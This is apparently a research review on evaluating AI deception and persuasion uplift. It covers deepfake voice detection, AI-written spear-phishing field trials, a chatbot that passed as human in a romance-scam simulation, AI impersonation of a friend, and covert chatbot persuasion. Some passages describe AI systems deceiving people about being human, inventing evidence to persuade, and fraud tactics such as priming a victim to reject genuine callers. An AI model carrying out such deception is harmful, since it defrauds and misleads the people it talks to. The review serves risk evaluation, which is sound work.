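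Knowing about deepfakes didn't protect the participants either. Their average age was 22, about 42% worked in IT, and 26 of the 31 had heard of deepfakes. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts, so the participants were probably better informed than most people fraudsters call. Knowing that fake voices exist is evidently different from being warned that one of these messages may be fake.

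The results also suggest that tests with forewarned listeners may exaggerate how much a better voice model helps a deceiver. If 84% of suspicious listeners find the fake and 3.2% of unwarned listeners do, then about 4% of the unwarned became suspicious. If a perfect clone reduced suspicious listeners to guessing, at 20%, detection would fall by 64 points among warned listeners but by only two or three points among unwarned ones, because the poor clone already fooled nearly all of them. These estimates are rough because the two questions differed and a better voice might also arouse less suspicion.

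The narrator asked only for an answer to a quiz question. A request to move money gives the target a reason to be suspicious whatever the voice sounds like, so the study can't show how many clerks would pay.

### Phishing emails with and without notice

Research on phishing offers a cleaner comparison, because informed and uninformed people did the same task. In *Phishing for the Truth*, Parsons, McCormac and colleagues (2013) asked 117 people to manage 50 emails in a role play, and told only half of them that the study was about phishing. The informed group handled phishing emails significantly better and took longer to decide.

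In *The design of phishing studies*, Parsons, McCormac and colleagues (2015) found that participants who were told about the test were better at telling phishing emails from real ones. In signal detection terms, the notice raised their sensitivity and didn't just lower their criterion for calling an email fraudulent. They treat this as a limit on how far the results of phishing studies generalise. Participants with formal training in information systems did worse overall, so technical education did not substitute for the notice.

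A warning may help people less when they have only a voice to judge, with no sender address or link to inspect. Levine argues that thinking carefully improves accuracy when the content of a message provides evidence, but that judgements of a speaker's manner depend mostly on whether the speaker happens to seem honest.

Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, report that people they had led to distrust the situation became less accurate at judging both truths and lies. Levine doubts their explanation that distrust makes people rely more on false beliefs about how liars behave. He points out that the behaviors people associate with lying are mostly uninformative, so relying on them shouldn't push accuracy below chance.

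The dispute is about human liars, but it suggests how a warning could affect the clerk. If the clone is good enough, listening more carefully won't reveal it and may only make the clerk more likely to doubt the real finance director. The warning can still help by prompting the clerk to call back. An experiment in which participants only hear a voice and judge whether it is real leaves out that benefit, so it may underestimate how much a warning helps.

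### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they know exactly what they are looking for. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In an early experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants searched for a target among other items. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

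Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 X-ray cases with breast cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% in the session. The images were the same, so the cancers can't have been harder to see in the clinic. But the session also took the cases out of ordinary clinical work, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

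Researchers first explained the effect as a criterion shift. Eye-tracking studies later found that searchers often don't look directly at a rare target and are more likely to dismiss it when they do.

Boredom may be a large part of why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. Dewis and colleagues still think rarity has some direct effect, partly because two decades of earlier research would otherwise be hard to explain.

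If they are right, an evaluator can't reproduce the problem just by making fakes rare in a short test. A volunteer may stay alert for twenty minutes however few of the items are fake, while a clerk's attention drifts over months of genuine invoices.

The rarity of a particular kind of search target can also matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see. Still, a clerk who deletes a phishing email every week could be unprepared for a cloned voice.

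Paying volunteers for each fake they catch is unlikely to cancel the effect of rarity. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that when researchers set a target's value against its frequency, frequency influenced the search more.

### Rare attacks by email

*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) looked for the same effect in office work. Participants handled 300 emails containing sensitive personal information, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks at the 1% rate were significantly more likely to succeed. The more attacks an automatic filter removes, the worse people become at catching the rest, which Sawyer and Hancock call a "prevalence paradox".

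Filters still reduce the number of successful attacks despite the paradox. If office workers missed attacks at the rates that Wolfe and colleagues found for visual search, 35 attacks would succeed among 1,000 messages of which half were attacks (7% of 500). If a filter reduced attacks to 1% of messages, only three would succeed (30% of 10), although each remaining attack would be about four times as likely to work. A dangerous-capability evaluation usually estimates the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so a test in which half of the messages are attacks would underestimate the model's success rate where attacks are rare.

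The effect may also limit what a deceiver gains from automation. An AI system can send thousands of fraudulent messages cheaply, but if many of them reach the same staff, attacks stop being rare and people may start to look for them. A fraudster avoids this by sending each firm only one message a year.

Other phishing experiments give less consistent results. *So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021) found that low prevalence can reduce sensitivity itself, whereas Josephs and colleagues found mainly a shift in criterion. But participants in all three of Sarno and Neider's experiments detected phishing at close to chance, so their sensitivity had little room to fall. *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection* (Wei, 2023) used real emails, of which 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% were phishing, depending on the group. The groups didn't differ significantly in sensitivity,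 criterion or the share of attacks they missed.

This null result is a reason not to assume that the large effects in visual search carry over to email. It isn't strong evidence that rarity is harmless, because tests at realistic rates produce very little data per person. At a rate of 1%, someone who reads 300 emails sees only three attacks, and would have to read 2,000 to see 20. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* cites this burden to explain why it is difficult to move beyond its own mix, in which half of the emails were phishing.

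An evaluator could recruit many people and give each one a single attack among a hundred ordinary messages. That would give a good estimate of the average success rate, though it couldn't show which people were vulnerable. Covert trials in workplaces can do this more cheaply, because targets' inboxes already contain genuine messages.

### When public suspicion rises

Evaluators control whether participants are warned and how many fakes they hear, but not how suspicious the public already is. The comparison by Müller and Choong suggests that public suspicion may have changed. Players of their online game caught almost as large a share of the fake voices in 2026 as in 2021, but accepted fewer of the genuine ones. The 2021 figures come from 472 players and 14,912 rounds analysed in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller and Pizzi, 2021).

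Sensitivity fell, as described earlier, and the criterion also moved from about zero to −0.10, meaning that players became slightly more inclined to call voices fake. With the 2021 criterion, they would have caught about 68% of the fakes in 2026 instead of 71%. Their greater suspicion therefore made up for about three points of lost detection, but it also led them to mistake about three or four more genuine voices in every hundred for fakes. The hit rate hardly moved even though both sensitivity and the criterion had changed, so an evaluator who had recorded only the hit rate in 2021 could easily have concluded that the result was still valid.

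The mix of clips could explain some of this apparent suspicion. Müller and Choong write that the game picks a genuine clip half of the time, but their overall accuracy of 68.7% is possible only if about 65% of the judgements were of fakes. Their results for different types of generator imply the same share. Players learned the right answer after every clip, so they could have noticed that most clips were fake and adjusted their answers. We can't tell whether this accounts for any of the change since 2021, because the mix in the earlier game can't be worked out from the published accuracy figures.

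The players had also chosen to play a game about spotting fakes, so they were already suspicious. A change in their answers doesn't necessarily mean that a clerk taking an ordinary call is any more likely to suspect a fake. To find out, researchers could repeat the voice-message experiment by Malinka and colleagues every year and see whether more people voice suspicion without being asked.

If general suspicion is rising, it probably won't make people better at detecting lies. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* cites research in which more trusting people believed more messages but were no worse at telling true ones from false ones. On that evidence, a less trusting public would catch more lies but also doubt more true statements.

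An evaluator can track changes in listeners by including the same old recordings, both genuine and fake, in every round of testing. If answers to those recordings change, the listeners have probably changed. If those answers stay the same while overall results shift, the new recordings are the likelier cause. Lavan and colleagues found that listeners judge the same voice differently depending on which other voices they hear, so the other clips should be similar in each round. It would also help to note the date of the test and whether a deepfake fraud had just been in the news.

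A deceiver can exploit a target's suspicion. For example, a fraudster might get a clerk to send money and warn the clerk to expect AI-generated calls from people posing as the bank. When the real bank calls to ask whether the payment was intended, the clerk may hang up on the only caller who could have stopped the transfer. An evaluation that counts only the fakes people believe would miss this fraud, which depends on the clerk rejecting a genuine voice.

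## Deception trials in everyday settings

Most of the experiments described so far changed one condition at a time and asked people for a judgement. In a smaller number of trials, researchers deceived people in their ordinary lives, or something close to that, and recorded what those people did. In these trials, haste, distraction, trust in the sender and lack of suspicion could act together, as they do on the clerk. AI systems mostly did about as well as human deceivers, though one did clearly worse and another apparently better. The AI systems' success rates varied widely, and the trials differed in so many ways that it is hard to say why.

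### AI-written phishing emails

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and university mailing lists, offering each a $5 gift card or donation. They told the volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails, but not that these would be phishing or that anyone would record clicks. Each volunteer then received one email. The click rate was 12% for generic spam, 54% for an email by human experts, and 54% for emails that an AI system wrote after looking up each recipient online, or 56% when a person could correct them first. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), gives the same rates.

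Each group had only about 25 people, so the true difference between the AI and the experts could be as large as 28 points in either direction. The AI also wrote a separate email to each person, while the experts wrote a single email for everyone in their group. Experts who had researched each recipient might have done better.

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier trial with 112 participants, found that emails by GPT-4 drew clicks from 30–44% of recipients, while emails that people designed with a set of expert rules drew 69–79%. AI had apparently caught up with people within a year, as its click rate rose by 10 to 24 points between the two trials and the human rate fell by 15 to 25. A less effective human email or a warier group of volunteers may explain as much of this change as better AI does.

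Heiding and colleagues point out that only 60 of their 101 volunteers showed any activity after signing up, so some of the others may not have read their email. The click rate among readers could therefore be higher than 54%. But dividing the clicks by 60 would overstate that rate, because the researchers counted a click as activity. Volunteers who read the email but neither clicked nor claimed the gift card would be counted as inactive, along with those who never opened it.

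Two of the same researchers later tested older people in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025). They recruited 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California for what they described as a behavioural study on emails. They sent 268 AI-written emails, between one and three per person, and 12 people (11%) clicked. The trial had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made these people easier to deceive. There is also too little data on each AI model to rank them. One model got no clicks from 40 emails, which is compatible with a true click rate of almost 9%.

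The older volunteers received emails from shared templates, whereas the AI tailored its emails to the students' own work, so the 11% and 54% figures don't show that older people are more careful than students. The workplace matters too. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) summarises a trial at three organisations from *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (Weinz, Zannone and colleagues, 2025), which found click rates above 30%, particularly at smaller companies.

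Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) made a much closer comparison between AI and human writing in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*. They worked with the security team of a large university that already sent its staff simulated phishing emails every month. Each of 9,129 employees received one email, written by either GPT-4 or a communications professional. The researchers gave both writers the same three topics, then lightly edited the human emails to match the AI's in sender, subject, personalisation and urgency. The click rate was 12.2% for the AI's emails and 10.9% for the professional's. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.1 to +2.5 percentage points, so the AI's wording was probably at least as effective.

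This comparison isolates the wording, but the researchers chose the stories, and a skilled fraudster's main advantage may be choosing a better one. Czybik and colleagues left more of that choice to the writer. They sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university, who had learned a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming and couldn't opt out. Small open AI models wrote the tailored emails using web search results about each employee. A senior researcher wrote to another 100 people and had five minutes to research each one and two minutes to write.

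| Type of email | Emails delivered | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Tailored, by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Tailored, by a person | 99 | 24.2% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the tailored AI emails, but that figure divides clicks by emails sent, while the other three use emails delivered.)

In a study by Czybik and colleagues, tailoring emails with AI raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8 among employees with public information online. The researchers conclude that tailoring almost tripled the click rate, but much of that gap comes from who received which email. Only employees with public information could get a tailored email, and most of the generic emails went to employees without any. Employees with public information clicked on generic emails about 6% of the time, compared with under 4% for those without.

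In the trial by Czybik and colleagues, the human writer did more than twice as well as the AI, a difference too large to attribute to chance. This is consistent with the tie that Heiding and colleagues found, because their experts had not tailored emails to individuals and their AI was a much stronger model. Czybik and colleagues used models that an attacker could run privately, and they treat their result as a lower bound. We can't infer much about the models of late 2026 from either trial.

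The success rate per email also leaves out much of the uplift from AI, because it doesn't measure how many more people the AI can reach. The human writer needed almost 12 hours for 100 emails, which works out at about two clicks an hour. The AI system had a lower success rate per email, but it produced roughly 80 emails an hour on one graphics processor, at about three cents each, for around eight clicks an hour.

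### What a click leaves out

All of these rates measure clicks, but a click rarely harms anyone by itself unless the page installs malicious software. The fraudster usually also needs the target to enter a password or approve a payment. Bethany and colleagues recorded whether employees then entered data, but did not store what they typed. The table combines the AI and human emails because the topic and apparent sender made far more difference than whether an AI or a person wrote the email.

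| Email | Clicked | Entered data | Share of clickers who entered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request from the recipient's supervisor | 21.5% | 10.9% | 50% |
| University notice about an event | 8.4% | 3.3% | 39% |
| Job offer from an unknown colleague | 4.7% | 1.1% | 23% |

The supervisor's email got between four and five times as many clicks as the job offer, but ten times as many people entered data in response to it. Comparing the emails by clicks alone would understate how much more dangerous the supervisor's email was. One likely reason for the difference is that people are more likely to click on a surprising job offer only to check whether it is real.

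In ordinary phishing exercises, people click links much more often than they submit login details. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) analyses 17 exercises that reached 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. On average, 12.5% of emails led to a click, but in the exercises that asked for login details, only 3.0% led the recipient to submit them.

A stolen password does not always lead to a loss. In a study of real phishing campaigns cited by Bethany and colleagues, Oest and colleagues found that at least 7.4% of visitors to the fraudulent sites gave up their credentials and later suffered a fraudulent transaction. In the university exercise, 44% of the people who clicked entered data. The two figures come from different populations and measure different things, but they suggest that many attacks fail after the target has made a mistake. One of the older volunteers who clicked,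 an 85-year-old retired doctor, told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

### A week of messages from a chatbot

In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster spends weeks building a friendship or romance by text message, then steers the victim towards a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated the trust-building stage. They told volunteers from a university community and its networks that the study was about how people form relationships online, and that each of them would chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days. One of the two was an AI system instructed to pass as human. Of the 32 volunteers who enrolled, 22 finished.

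The human and AI partners followed similar agendas, based on the methods of real scammers but limited to platonic conversation. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46%) and the human partners persuaded four (18%). Volunteers also reported significantly more trust in the AI and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

Gressel and colleagues describe the difference in compliance as significant, but it is only six people. Since every volunteer received both requests, the right test depends on how many complied with one partner but not the other. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.03. If just one of them refused the AI, the p-value rises to 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence for greater trust in the AI is stronger, with a p-value of 0.007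 for the overall score.

The partners also recommended different apps for different reasons. The human suggested a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, which some volunteers may have found more useful. A fairer test would have swapped the apps for half of the volunteers.

The human partners were recruited from a university and given six hours of training, but news coverage in August 2026 made them sound more formidable. Prada (2026), for example, calls them scammers in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and that criminal syndicates force many of them to work. The trial shows that the AI outdid novices at winning trust, which is a weaker claim about uplift than outdoing experienced scammers.

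The trial also leaves out two hard parts of the fraud, getting the target to reply and asking for money. The volunteers had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, whereas a real target can ignore the first message. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations and learned that senior staff take over when it is time to ask for money. The more realistic threat may be an AI that wins the victim's trust and then hands the conversation to an experienced criminal, an arrangement the trial didn't test.

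After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Some had briefly had doubts during the week, but nearly all of those who did had decided that they were talking to a person. One had asked the AI directly and accepted its excuse. Gressel and colleagues attributed the later accuracy to hindsight. Once the volunteers knew that there was an AI, they also only had to choose between two partners. Similarly, in the voice-message experiment by Malinka and colleagues, most people could pick out the fake only after learning that there was one.

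### An AI that impersonates a friend

A fraudster who writes to the clerk as the finance director has to pass as someone the clerk knows, unlike the chatbot in the romance scam, which had to pass as a stranger. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of impersonation with the Personal Imitation Game. A judge chats by text for up to ten minutes with two players under aliases, one a particular friend of the judge and the other an impersonator, then decides which is the friend.

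In 30 games with only human players, the impersonator fooled the judge 13 times (43%). The judges did little better than guessing, even though the people in each group knew each other well.

The researchers then built an AI system to imitate their lead author, using ten years of his messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. Twenty of his friends, all men, took part. They had known him for six and a half years on average. They knew that one player in each game would be an impersonator, but not that any player was an AI.

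In ten games the AI competed with a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and the judge chose the AI seven times. In another 20 games the AI competed with the author himself, and the judge again chose the AI seven times. Neither result differs significantly from an even split. The second result is compatible with a true success rate for the AI between 18% and 57%, so the author's friends may be good at telling him from the AI or unable to do so at all. Reliably distinguishing a 35% success rate from 50% would take about 85 games.

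The author also played two games at once, which may have made him seem less like himself and so helped the AI.

Before revealing the deception, Wellyanto and colleagues asked the 20 friends whether any player might have been an AI, and six said they had suspected it. This result is hard to interpret because the question itself could prompt suspicion, and the researchers didn't ask it after games with only human players. The friends were also expecting a human impostor, so they could explain odd replies as a bad impression. Several noticed that the AI overused the author's favourite emojis and phrases.

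Judges weren't allowed to ask personal questions unrelated to the chat's topic, because that would have made the game too easy. This rule removed the defence that would probably help the clerk most. Such a question stopped the attempted Ferrari fraud that Ho and colleagues describe. Shared memories still came up in at least one game, when a judge recognised the author from his mention of a trip to New Orleans. The same exchange was in the AI's own chat, but the AI had not picked up on it.

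The clerk is an easier target in other ways. The judges were looking for an impostor and could compare him with the real man, while the clerk sees only one set of messages and has little reason to doubt them. Wellyanto and colleagues argue that an imitation that survives this scrutiny would pass more easily in everyday conversation, where people assume by default that others are who they claim to be. That seems right for casual messages, but a request for money might prompt the kind of personal question that the game ruled out.

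### What realism costs

Random assignment can show researchers why one message worked better than another, even in a busy workplace. Bethany and colleagues found that the AI's notice about an event drew more clicks than the professional's (10.3% against 6.7%), and they could attribute the difference to the text because recipients were assigned to the notices at random. They couldn't explain in the same way why 10.9% of people entered data after an email supposedly from their supervisor. That rate also depends on other circumstances of the recipients' day, which the researchers neither varied nor measured.

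Of the 463 people who entered data, 34 answered a questionnaire, and their answers give some idea of why people were deceived. Some had been busy and stressed. Others had felt pressure because the email seemed to come from their supervisor, and a few had discussed the same topic with their real supervisor earlier that day. Time pressure, authority and coincidence all seem to have played a part, but the trial can't show how many of these people would have resisted if they had been less busy. An organisation would want to know this when deciding whether to give its staff more time or to verify senders.

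The romance-scam trial doesn't establish why volunteers trusted the AI more than the human partner. They may have done so because the AI wrote more sympathetically, or because it was available whenever they wanted to talk. If availability explains the result, a criminal group could get the same effect by hiring more people, and a better model would add little. Giving the human and the AI the same hours and number of messages would help separate these explanations.

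*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) was a controlled survey that showed people AI-written phishing messages with increasing amounts of personal detail about their work. Participants knew what the study was about. They found the most personalised messages the most convincing and more often said they would click on them, while wrong or vague details made them suspicious. Their answers can't be used to estimate how many people would click in real life. The survey also can't separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of mentioning a co-worker, because every message that mentioned one was also at the highest level of personalisation.

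An experiment can use a realistic task and still vary only one thing. Zhan and Such (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots with different instructions. Chatbots instructed to extract personal information obtained significantly more of it than ordinary ones, and the most effective used social strategies. The study measured what people actually disclosed, and random assignment allowed the researchers to attribute the difference to the instructions. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes a similar approach to studying phone fraud. AI callers phoned participants playing a company's employees, and each new group received stronger warnings about giving sensitive data to strangers. This design can show how much a warning helps during a live conversation, though the participants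 had no real employer to protect.

Small trials can reliably detect only large differences. The trial by Heiding and colleagues had 25 people per group, enough to detect differences of about 40 percentage points or more, which is roughly the gap they found between AI emails and generic spam. Bethany and colleagues had about 4,500 people per group and could detect a difference of two points. But groups that large generally come from employers that already run phishing exercises, so the targets have had more training than most people.

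Trials that ask for consent or brief participants beforehand appear to understate the danger of deception. Heiding and Lermen suspect that their older volunteers were more cautious because they knew about the study and received several emails within a few days. Czybik and colleagues expect that their advance notice lowered click rates, and cite an experiment by Baillon and colleagues in which people clicked more often without a warning.

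Requiring consent can also make deception look more effective than it is. The university volunteers in the 2024 trial had just responded to an invitation to take part in research and were expecting emails from people they didn't know. The experts' email then offered them a research opportunity. People who answer one such message may well be unusually likely to answer another, so the 54% could be too high for students in general. Similarly, the volunteers who stayed in the romance-scam study for the full week may have been more willing than most people to talk to strangers and do what a partner in the study asked.

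Larger samples and better cover stories could reduce these problems, but they can't make the stakes real. Researchers may ask people to install a harmless app or type into a form that saves nothing, but they can't take someone's savings to test whether the person would hand them over. In the clerk's case, they could measure whether a fake request reaches the payment screen, then stop the payment. Estimating how many such payments would have gone through, and how many a bank would have caught or recovered, requires records of real fraud. Those records would rarely show whether the fraudster had used AI, and they would omit victims who never reported their loss.

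## Conditions that make AI persuasion weaker

Laboratory tests probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion that relies on long arguments. Much of language models' measured effect on opinions comes from such arguments, which are full of relevant claims that the models produce faster than a person could. They work on volunteers who have agreed to read them. A hurried clerk on a bad phone line may be easy to deceive, but is a poor audience for a long argument. Other people may never start the conversation, may hear the other side later, or may have forgotten the argument by the time it matters.

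### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, meaning the plans were filed before data collection, with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was an AI or a human. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

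The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to professionals. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions relative to the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
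| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI faced strong human persuaders. Only about the top tenth of the tournament's 1,154 entrants went on to face it. The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers had each held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best persuader in each group could win £1,000, except among the ordinary workers, where the top tenth got £10 each.

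Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their one-point gain in persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

In the fourth experiment, an AI or one of 18 canvassers tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 study bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The paper's abstract describes the AI as nearly three times as effective, though the ratio from these estimates is 3.2. The ratio is imprecise because the 95% confidence interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain, with an interval from 11.3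 to 18.1 pence.

### When the AI has to slow down

In the first experiment, the debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words and answered in under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues held some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and pace, with replies that averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

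Slowing the AI therefore removed its advantage over the best-prepared humans, but most of its effect remained. If it tied with the coached debaters, it still moved opinions by about 9.7 points, or 70% of the 13.9 that the unrestricted AI achieved. Even with a tie, a slow AI could still offer uplift, because it can hold thousands of conversations at a time, whereas a champion debater can hold only one and has to be paid.

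Hackenburg and colleagues favour the number of claims as the explanation. The restriction cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. Participants also rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it, while their enjoyment of the conversation fell only about half as much.

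The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had made things up. The experiments tested persuasion, not deception, but a model would apparently have lost little persuasiveness by inventing its evidence.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much less persuasive an AI is when it has room for fewer claims. Its effect fell by 4.2 points when it went from 37 claims to 12, or about 2.6 points each time the number halved. If that rate held for even fewer claims, a text message with room for three would move people by about 4.5 points, no more than an ordinary online worker managed in a full conversation.

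Much of the AI's advantage in speed should disappear on a phone call, even on a perfect line. People speak at about 150 words a minute, a synthetic voice can't go much faster without sounding odd, and a human caller no longer has to type. But Hackenburg and colleagues tested only typed conversation, and they point out that people may be more or less persuasive when their partners can hear or see them. They also restricted length and speed together, so it is unclear from their result which of the two mattered.

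AI may also be less persuasive when people don't read its replies closely. Each of the AI's 294-word replies takes well over a minute to read, so someone who only glances at one misses most of its claims. This fits the older finding, described earlier, that distraction weakens strong arguments.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in survey experiments such as these pay attention to what the AI writes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which the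 AI openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The covert effect could be zero or somewhat larger than estimated. If the three groups were equal in size, simply comparing two of them would give a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, although adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow it. Even at the top of that range, eight weeks of covert argument would have had only a third of the effect of one open conversation.

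The covert and open treatments differed in much more than secrecy, so the results don't show that covert persuasion doesn't work. The covert chatbot had to wait for the user to raise the topic, and then argued for the policy to someone who wanted help with something else. The researchers arranged the open conversation, which was about the policy throughout. It also came last, so its effect had less time to fade.

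In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect by an estimated two points or more on each of 60 British policy issues, while a simpler label made little difference. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a brief intervention also gave people some protection. The open conversation therefore seems to have worked despite its openness, most likely because people read far more argument about the policy.

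Weak models can't explain the small covert effect either. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which leading models changed views more than standard campaign advertisements did. Joshua Kalla worked on both projects, so the contrast isn't a dispute between researchers who believe in AI persuasion and those who doubt it. The models can persuade people in an arranged conversation, but Velez and colleagues argue that a chatbot can't make its users have one, and conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies.

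### Would anyone give a chatbot ten minutes?

Ben Tappin, a psychologist at the London School of Economics, has run some of the largest experiments on AI persuasion. He and his co-authors expect the most persuasive conditions, in which people engage at length with dense arguments, to be among the hardest to achieve in the real world, according to *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, the university's account of one of those experiments. Tappin also co-wrote the study with the debaters, which describes its 14-minute conversations as hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. It adds that the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive the message is, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion.

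The psychologist David Rand, whose experiments found that chatbots could sway voters, calls getting people to engage "a high bar to clear" in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) note in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion forces exposure, so it leaves out whether people consider the outreach legitimate.

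Political scientists have long divided persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. With a term for fading, the average effect on everyone a campaign contacts is

average shift = share who engage × shift among those who engage × share of the shift that lasts

A survey experiment measures the middle term and sets the other two to one.

AI persuasion has little effect on a population when few people engage with the AI. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a US campaign whose chatbot texted voters before the 2026 midterm elections and got replies from 1.7% of them. *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people (0.9%) were willing to discuss politics with an AI. If everyone who replied to the campaign's texts had moved by 13 points, roughly what the AI achieved against the debaters, the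 average shift among all the voters contacted would have been 0.2 points. The true figure was probably lower, because many of those who replied must have stopped after a message or two.

Tadepalli goes further and argues that AI persuasion has had no visible effect outside experiments. Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because advertisements aren't conversations and many other things affect elections. A shift of 0.2 points would also be far too small to see in election results. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) more cautiously concludes that AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab, and stresses how hard this is to know.

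Human campaigners also face low engagement, since people ignore their leaflets and calls. Low engagement reduces the absolute danger of AI persuasion, but not necessarily its uplift over human campaigning. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with ordinary campaigning on both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, the study estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. On those estimates AI is cheaper, but its advantage is much smaller than tests on a captive audience might suggest.

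### Corrections and the passage of time

In most persuasion experiments, people hear one side and then answer the study's questions. Voters usually hear several sides, and someone being deceived may talk to a person who knows the truth.

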